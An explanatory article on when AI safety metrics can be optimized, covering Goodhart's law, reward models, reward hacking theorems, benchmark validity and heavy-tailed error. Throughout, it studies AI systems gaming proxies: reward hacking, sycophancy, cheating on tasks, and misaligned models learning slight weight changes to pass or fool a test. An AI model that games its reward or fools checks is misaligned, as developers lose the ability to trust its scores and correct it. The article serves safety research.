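# Criteria for judging whether an AI safety metric is robust enough to optimize directly

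## What it means to optimize a safety metric

A safety metric is a procedure that assigns a number to an AI system, or to one of its outputs, to track a property that developers want the system to have, such as honesty, harmlessness, or resistance to attack. Developers can only measure a finished system with the metric, or they can optimize the metric, which means training the system, or choosing among candidate systems, to raise the number. Computers can produce scores far faster than human experts can make judgments, which makes optimization attractive. But the score can rise while the property stays the same or gets worse.

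Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be honest, meaning that the chatbot asserts only what it believes and admits when it is unsure. The company cannot measure honesty directly, so it pays people to mark which of two answers seems more honest and builds an automatic score from their marks. Honesty is the property here, and the score is the safety metric. The score is a proxy, a metric that tracks its property imperfectly. The raters cannot check every claim, so they will tend to favour answers that cite a source, concede a small doubt and keep a measured tone. Honest chatbots often give answers like these, but so can a dishonest one.

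### How a score puts pressure on a system

The company's automatic score comes from a reward model, a model that predicts human judgments and whose output then serves as a training signal. Engineers usually build one from an ordinary language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, calls the reward model the optimization target, so it matters what the number means. Suppose the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂. Under the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is

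exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

When one answer scores a point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that the rater prefers it. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. The scores predict raters' verdicts, so they estimate honesty only to the extent that those verdicts do.

Reinforcement learning applies the score most directly. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats with new prompts. No step in this loop refers to honesty, so if expressing doubt in the opening sentence raises the score, the algorithm makes the chatbot do it more often, whether or not the chatbot has any doubts.

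Developers usually limit the optimization with a penalty. In Lambert's formulation, training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized chatbot's output distribution has moved from the original's. To compute the divergence, developers sample answers from the optimized chatbot, divide each answer's probability under the optimized chatbot by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero if the chatbot hasn't changed. Developers choose β, and a large β keeps the chatbot close to the original.

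Best-of-n selection is simpler. The chatbot writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Rejection sampling is closely related, but the developers then train the chatbot on the highest-scoring answers, which changes it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates exactly how much pressure best-of-n selection applies, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for its KL divergence. The divergence is about 0.6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for the best of 4 answers, 3.2 for the best of 64, and 10 for the best of 60,000. Because it grows so slowly with n, best-of-n selection suits only light optimization. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarization,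 reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar effect. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without optimization, and a tiny, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding almost no divergence. A statement that a metric is safe "up to 10 nats" therefore means little unless it specifies the optimization method.

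The same selection procedure can also reduce one fault and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on models that researchers had deliberately given some fault. The researchers trained each model on a selection of its own answers, chosen by an independent reward model. This reduced emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that grows out of narrow training) in 15 of 20 runs, though the shift was only about half a percentage point. It systematically worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

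Developers can also optimize a metric by using it to choose between systems. A company might train several chatbots with different data or algorithms, score each for honesty and release the winner. This selects weights by their score even if the score was never used as a training signal. Luck can also inflate the winning score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods against deception and other faults. They warned that the top result was "biased upwards" because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and they kept a separate benchmark out of the search. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random (normally distributed) error, the best score would typically be more than two and a half standard errors above the average.

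### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". As it applies to AI, Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the property it is meant to measure once someone makes it a target.

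The honesty score shows why we should expect this. The company's raters saw answers from an ordinary chatbot, and in those answers a measured tone may well have correlated with honesty. Optimization then produces kinds of answers the raters never saw, because they score well, and the correlation may not hold for them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the metric in ways that do not serve the property, and overoptimization when training continues past the point where the property stops improving and starts to fall.

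Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, the more familiar problem in machine learning. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model still scores well on new examples, because it has become better at producing outputs that the reward model scores highly. Testing it on more questions scored by the same reward model therefore won't expose the problem. To detect it, developers need a gold measurement, which is a more trusted and usually more expensive measurement of the property that is kept out of the optimization.

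OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user said. In Lambert's account, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that signal overpowered the main rewards during training. The updated model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests preferred it. Some expert testers said it "felt off", but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

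Still, light optimization of an imperfect metric can do real good, so the slogan is stronger than the evidence supports. With WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that choosing the best of just four answers by the proxy significantly increased human preference for the model's answers. Lambert teaches that optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it, but that claim depends heavily on the words "hard enough". How soon the benefit runs out depends on how the metric diverges from the property it is meant to measure, and researchers commonly distinguish four ways this happens.

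### Selecting with a test and training on it

The route by which pressure arrives matters as well as the amount. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, made the point with a small example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the use of proxies in training, restates. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

A developer has a list of training ideas, nine in ten of which produce a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what the developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, any misaligned model that fails the test could pass it after a very slight change to its weights. If the developer trains a hundred models, one from each idea, the expected result is that 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, while 1 aligned and 81 misaligned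 models fail.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| All models | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose the developer trains a model from a random idea, runs the test at the end, discards the model if it fails, and starts again with another idea. By Bayes' rule, the first model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test, because 9 of the 18 models that pass are aligned.

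Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Almost every model will pass. But the shortest way for a misaligned model to pass is the slight change in weights that fools the test, and training will probably find it. The share of aligned models stays at about 10%, and the developer can no longer tell which ones they are. MacDermott acknowledged that only the 50% can be proved from the set-up, since the 10% is a judgment about how training behaves.

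His analogy was a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Stopping strangers and asking each to translate a phrase will probably find one, but if the donor advertises the phrase on a poster, the prize will go to the first passer-by who looks up the translation on a phone.

A critic replied that the example holds fixed the very thing that training might change. The reply puts Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

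odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The first factor on the right is the base rate, expressed as odds, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. Both depend on how the developer trains. When MacDermott's developer uses the test only for selection, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the result is even odds, or 50%. When the developer trains on the test, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the result equals the base rate that training produces. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the result would exceed the 50% break-even point, and the developer would have been wrong to hold the test back. A smaller gain can suffice if the test still partly separates the two kinds of model. For example, a base rate of 30%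 with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 9 to 7, or about 56%.

The critic's argument that training on a test could raise the base rate that much depended on timing. A weak model early in training may have no settled aims and no skill at faking, so training it to pass the test may shape its aims. The same training on a capable model with settled aims mostly teaches it to fake. This conjecture is plausible, but the critic offered no experiment to support it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* leans towards the same view on informal grounds. The usual methods for making chatbots helpful and harmless already train on proxies, such as a judge's opinion of the output, and the resulting models behave well in most contexts, though they still cheat on some tasks.

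A bad enough test can do harm by either route. If the honesty score rewarded chatbots for confessing few mistakes, a well-meaning chatbot with minor faults would fail more often than one that concealed everything. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1, so the company would do better to release the first chatbot it trained than to use that score to choose one.

Selecting also costs more than the example suggests. Only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer should expect to pay for five or six full training runs. A developer who can afford only one run must care most about the chance that the first model is aligned. In practice, training ideas are also not independent, because they share authors, data and assumptions. Each failure is therefore some evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer thought. Developers also rarely pick the next idea at random. The agents used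 by Chen and colleagues read a leaderboard of earlier scores before each new proposal, and a search guided by those scores begins to resemble training on the test.

So neither policy is always better. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends gathering several different proxies, training on some and keeping the rest for evaluation. This works to the extent that the proxies fail in different places. For example, the company could train on its raters' opinions and hold back a set of questions for which it has independent knowledge of what the chatbot believes. A second panel of raters with the same blind spots would add very little.

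### The question in exact form

A claim that a safety metric is robust is too vague to assess unless it specifies the metric, the domain, and the optimization pressure under which a higher score still means more of the property. The domain is the range of inputs and situations that the claim covers, and the pressure includes both the method and the amount of optimization. Six conditions might make a metric robust in this sense.

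- The metric constitutes the property, so that within a stated domain no system can satisfy it without having the property.
- The metric rests on exact ground truth, because a program can decide without error whether an output meets a formally stated condition.
- The metric's incentives favour truth, because a system gets its best expected score by reporting what it actually believes.
- The metric carries a certificate, a proof that the system's behaviour stays within bounds for every input in a stated set.
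- An adapting adversary computes the metric, which means that evaluators redesign or retrain the attack against each system they score.
- The metric's link to the property is causal, so that training can raise the score only by way of the property itself.

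## Metrics that constitute a property and metrics that only indicate it

A metric is constitutive if, within a stated domain, no system can satisfy it without having the property. It is an indicator if it normally accompanies the property but a system can satisfy it without having the property. The test is to try to describe a system, real or hypothetical, that scores perfectly but lacks the property. If the description makes sense, the metric is an indicator, and a developer who optimizes it may build that system.

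The company's honesty score is only an indicator, since a dishonest chatbot can also please the raters. A constitutive metric is possible for a simpler property, such as whether all of the chatbot's replies are 500 characters or shorter. A program that counts the characters in every reply measures this property completely, but developers rarely worry about properties that simple.

Published benchmarks can fail the test too. In R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 stored records of AI agents at work as unsafe or benign. One way to score the labels is specificity, the share of benign records that the model labels benign. A model that always answers "benign" gets a perfect specificity score without detecting any of the unsafe records.

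R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what a model would get by always answering "unsafe". Its recall is 1, and its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. So its F1 is

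2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models tested scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some degree. The model o3-mini labelled 97% of the benign records correctly but scored only 0.702.

F1 is a harder case than specificity because only a model that labels every record correctly gets an F1 of 1. By the test above, a perfect F1 constitutes correct labelling of those 571 records. But training seldom ends at a perfect score, and at lower scores a model that always gives the same answer beats models that do the task. Before optimizing a metric, a developer therefore needs to know how it ranks imperfect systems as well as what a perfect score means.

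### Partial requirements and the choice of domain

Satisfying a constitutive metric is sufficient for having the property. Many safety metrics are only necessary conditions, meaning that every system with the property satisfies them, but so do some systems without it. Suppose an assistant must keep a company's passwords secret, and a program searches each reply for any password on a list. The search makes no mistakes, so every assistant that keeps the passwords secret passes. But an assistant that reveals the passwords spelled backwards also passes, and a more accurate search would not catch it, because the program only looks for the passwords as listed.

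A perfect score on a metric can also be sufficient for a property without being necessary. An assistant that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, so a perfect refusal rate guarantees harmlessness in that sense, but optimizing for it would make the assistant useless. Even a metric that constitutes a property can be a bad target if the developers care about anything else.

The verdict also depends on how the developers word the property. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the audit, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and grades how much of each task they complete. The safety score is one minus the average grade, regardless of whether the agent refused. An agent that was willing to help with every crime but unable to complete any step would therefore score a perfect 1. This agent has the property if the property is doing no damage on these tasks, but not if it is declining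 to help criminals, and a more capable version would be dangerous. The highest score among 18 models, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest result on a test of graduate-level science. Low capability can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model with the lowest science result scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

Whether a metric constitutes a property or only indicates it also depends on the domain. Suppose a developer has 500 dangerous prompts and a judge that never makes a mistake. The rate of harmful answers on those prompts constitutes harmlessness on them, but it only indicates harmlessness on any wider domain, because a model could memorize the 500 prompts, refuse them all, and help anyone who rewords one.

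*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of adversarial prompts. Only two looked for unforeseen risks, and only 72 documented their own blind spots.

Even where the prompts cover the right topics, a model's failure rate on a test set can differ greatly from its failure rate in use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often users send such prompts. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hateful or toxic ones (95.1%), but hateful and toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a large sample of real conversations. The estimated frequency of an unrefused request is therefore about one in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in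 15,000 for hate and toxicity. These are estimates of exposure rather than harm, because every unrefused request is counted as equally bad.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. They can't check a test of anxiety or intelligence by observing the attribute directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging such a test by whether its scores behave as a theory of the attribute predicts. For example, scores on an anxiety test should correlate with scores on other anxiety tests (later called convergent validity) and should not correlate too strongly with scores on a vocabulary test (later called discriminant validity).

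Defining a property as whatever a metric measures makes the metric constitutive by definition, but it doesn't produce the property the developer wanted. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that says what it believes, and defines "honesty" as a high score from its reward model. A chatbot that scores high is then "honest" by definition, but it may still say things it doesn't believe.

In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues set a stricter condition, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This rules out a score that correlates with honesty only because both rise with something else. The condition is still too weak to make optimization safe, because other things can also raise the score. For example, honesty may raise a chatbot's score while flattery raises it more easily. Only an intervention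 can show whether raising the score raises the property.

Language-model benchmarks often fall short of much weaker standards. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as that of "harmlessness". A contested definition undermines the test at the start of this section, because people will disagree about whether the imagined system lacks the property. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

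A random sample of test items from a clearly defined domain supports an estimate for the whole domain, at least until someone trains on the sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

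### Safety scores that track general ability

If a safety score mostly measures how capable a model is, a developer can raise it by building a bigger model and announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this practice safetywashing and measured how many benchmarks allow it. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

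| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

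For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Roughly half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

The choice of formula can decide the matter. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Two common measures of calibration are the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error. Comparing chat models on one large knowledge test, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score, in the form they decompose, is a sum:

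Brier score = (squared calibration error) + (average of p × (1 − p)),

where p is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. Lower is better. Take a model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A second model is right 95% of the time but always claims to be certain. Its Brier score is 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05, which beats the calibrated model. A calibration error of zero, on the other hand, constitutes calibration on the test questions. It would still only indicate honesty, since a model can report its confidence accurately on a test and mislead people elsewhere.

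A high correlation with capabilities does not prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should then work on problems that will not go away with scale. They also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a random number generator would also have a correlation near zero.

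The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on the formula in newer models. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while specificity had a correlation of 0.16. The audit also showed that such figures are unstable, since the correlation between specificity and MMLU had been 0.85 in the first nine models tested. Across seven models, specificity on R-Judge also seemed to trade off against safety on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

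Some scores did agree. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test, after adjustment for academic knowledge. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that they measure the same narrow property, but much weaker evidence about safety in general.

### When a proxy reverses the true ranking

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat invalid benchmarks and reward hacking as versions of one problem, in which selection or training exposes a gap between a number and its target. Reinforcement learning offers a way to state that problem exactly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value J is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted. The true reward expresses what the developers want, and the proxy reward is what they train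 on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

Some pair of policies has opposite orders under the true reward and the proxy. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, one outcome can never score higher than another that the owner prefers. If it gives a point for the attic alone, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

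Skalse and colleagues proved two theorems about when a proxy can avoid every reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both and corrects one. The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and they exclude trivial rewards, under which all policies score the same. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

- If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities), then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent.
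- If the set of policies is finite and their visit counts do not all lie on one line, then for every reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it.

A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted like the rewards. The condition about the line corrects the original theorem, which required only two policies with different visit counts. A policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so if all the counts lie on one line, the value under any reward must rise steadily along the line, fall steadily, or stay flat. Two non-trivial rewards then give either the same ranking of the policies or opposite rankings.

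A small example shows why the two theorems come out so differently. Take three policies, A, B and C.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| C 90% of the time, otherwise A | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If A, B and C are the only policies available, the proxy doesn't reverse the order of any pair. It ties B and C, whose true values differ, but ties are allowed. If we add a policy that picks at random at the start, acting as C 90% of the time and as A otherwise, its true value is 1.8 and its proxy value is 0.9. B then has a higher proxy value than this policy but a lower true value. The same reversal occurs whenever the probability of choosing C is strictly between one half and one.

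The tie caused the problem, and an exact but partial requirement produces such ties because it gives the same score to systems that differ in the part of the property it leaves out. Once policies can vary continuously, a small change can break the tie in favor of the worse system. Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores does not help, because that set also contains an open set, within which such small changes are still possible.

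### Judging a proxy by where it leads

The first theorem is less damaging to safety metrics than it sounds, because it forbids any reversal anywhere, which is much stricter than requiring the best policy under the proxy to be a good one. Suppose C's proxy value in the example were 1.1 instead of 1. C would then be the best policy under both rewards, and an optimizer that fully maximized the proxy would deliver exactly what the developers wanted. The pair would still be hackable, because the 90% mixture would have a proxy value of 0.99, which is still below B's.

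Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Many reversals involve policies that would never arise in training. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so.

The strictness has a purpose, though, because training often stops short of the best policy and nobody can predict its path. A system that moved from the 90% mixture to B would improve on the proxy while its true value fell from 1.8 to 1, and if training stopped there, the existence of C would not undo the loss. The theorem therefore shows that an imperfect proxy cannot guarantee that every improvement is real. It does not show that optimizing the proxy will end badly, and because it does not involve the optimizer's ability, it is separate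 from arguments about systems that outsmart their evaluators.

One alternative is to look only at the optimum. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the best policy available. The proxy in the example passes this test when C's proxy value is 1.1. The paper also argues that correcting a misspecified proxy's reward for only a few transitions between states can be enough to recover the best behaviour.

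Requiring the best policy is still a high standard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. It counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if this happens to a policy that maximizes it. Mediocre results are therefore not hacking unless they are worse than the base policy's. In the example, ending up at B is an improvement if the developers started from A, but hacking if they started from the 90% mixture.

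One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. The researchers found reward hacking in all five environments they tried, which also included insulin dosing and a chatbot trained on human preferences.

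Their definition comes with a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and the optimized policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the optimized policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the optimized policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, and the developers can no longer rule out a loss.

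An indicator metric can therefore be safe to optimize over a limited distance from the base policy, provided the developers know how well it correlates with the property on that policy's behaviour. Estimating this correlation requires a trusted measurement of the property on the same behaviour, which is hard to get for honesty. Laidlaw and colleagues faced a similar problem in their chatbot experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. They did not train a chatbot directly on the larger model because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

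## Four ways a metric comes apart from its property

A score can rise for several reasons when the property it is meant to measure does not, and a remedy for one may not address another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these reasons into four kinds, which can serve as a checklist for any metric a developer is considering optimizing.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Question to ask of the metric | Evidence that would answer it |
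|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | How large are the errors, and how often are they huge? | A gold measurement of the top scorers |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches a region where the score no longer relates to the property as it did | Over what range has anyone compared the score with the property? | Gold measurements at each stage as optimization increases |
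| Causal | An intervention raises the score by a route that bypasses the property | Does this way of raising the score also raise the property? | An experiment that raises the score that way and measures the property separately |
| Adversarial | A party with other aims acts on the metric | Who gains from a high score, and what do they know about the metric? | Attacks by testers who know at least as much |

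A single metric can fail in all four ways. Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when a developer only selects among candidates. Causal failure requires the developer to change something, and adversarial failure requires a second party.

### Regressional failure

When the company releases the highest-scoring of many chatbots, that chatbot's score overstates its honesty because part of the score is luck, as in Chen and colleagues' search.

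To see how much the score overstates, write

score = property + error,

and measure each from its average, so that zero is ordinary. Assume that the property and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b. If the score is m and the property is g, the error must be m − g. The relative likelihood of g is therefore

exp(−g² / 2a) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2b).

As a function of g this is another normal curve, so its average lies at its peak. At the peak g/a = (m − g)/b, which gives

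expected property = m × a / (a + b).

If the property has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, the expected property is 0.8 of the score. A chatbot that scores 3 has an expected honesty of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6. The developer should discount the score by a fifth, but the failure is mild because a higher score still means a higher expected property, however hard the developer selects.

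Rescoring the winner on new questions removes the effect of luck in the choice of questions, but finding the reward model's own errors still requires a gold measurement.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The mild result depends on errors following a normal curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault in the reward model and gets an enormous score, although its honesty is only average. All other answers follow the normal model above. Best-of-n selection picks a fault-triggering answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

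| Answers compared | Chance that a faulty answer wins | Winner's expected property without faults | Winner's expected property with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.0 |

With 100,000 answers, the gains from selection are gone, and the winner is no more honest than an answer picked at random. Yet a trial on 500 answers would have a 95% chance of containing no faulty answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a metric is wrong only about the top fraction δ of scores, best-of-n selection hardly gets worse until n approaches 1/δ.

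How soon optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward depends on how common the overrated outputs are before optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a small example. Under one proxy, increasing n in best-of-n selection raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. Under a second proxy, which overrates an output that was already common, the true reward falls from the start.

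The fault is a crude example of a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Under a light-tailed normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values beyond 4 standard deviations are also beyond 5. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, 51% of the values beyond 4 are also beyond 5. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives that the largest of K draws from a power law with exponent α grows roughly as K^(1/α). With an exponent of 3, taking a thousand times as many draws makes the typical maximum ten times as large. With a normal distribution, going from 10 draws to 10,000 raises the average maximum only from 1.5 to 3.9 standard deviations.

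When the property and the error both have light tails, a very high score most likely comes partly from each, but when the error has a heavy tail, it more likely comes from one enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting scores above a threshold as the threshold rises, assuming that the error is independent of the property.

- If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense) and the property's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected property of the selected systems returns to the ordinary average.
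- If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the property has no upper limit, the expected property rises without limit.

The first result, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, means only that all the gain from selection is lost. An error that is independent of the property cannot make selection worse than random, because a system with more of the property always has a better chance of clearing the threshold. So if selecting for a high score leaves developers with less of the property than a random choice would, the error must depend on the property.

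An exponential error tail is the borderline case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a property spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. If the error averages 0.1, the expected property among items scoring above a threshold reaches 0.90 when the threshold reaches 1, and stays there at higher thresholds. When the property and the error both follow power laws, the score becomes an excellent guide to the property among the top scorers if the property has the heavier tail, but the two become negatively correlated there if the error does.

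El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from their heavy-tailed cases that a developer should keep at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and property. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 48%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too cautious for many metrics. In the normal example, the correlation is 0.89, and the top 1% of scorers still have an average property 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. In one of their own power-law examples, the rule would limit selection to the top one in 256 candidates, but the negative correlation appeared only at around one in four million.

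Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers use to keep an optimized chatbot close to the original. Suppose the original chatbot's answers score above x with probability 1/x³, so that scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average score rises by about 15 points, while the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, compared with about 0.6 for best-of-4 selection. Nearly all the chatbot's answers are the same as before, so its honesty has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that policies like this exist whenever the original chatbot's scores have a heavy tail, though not that training will find them. A limit on the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their guarantee, would rule out this change because its χ² divergence is about 100 million.

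Best-of-n selection cannot exploit the loophole in this way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits the score's growth, but the property can still fall back to average, as in the faulty reward model example.

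### No, benign, weak and strong failure

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separates two possible effects of raising the threshold. The correlation between score and property among the selected systems can fade, and the expected value of the property can stop rising.

| Case | Correlation among selected systems | Expected property | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
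| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed property, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum | Normal property and normal error |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed property, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the property is lowest |

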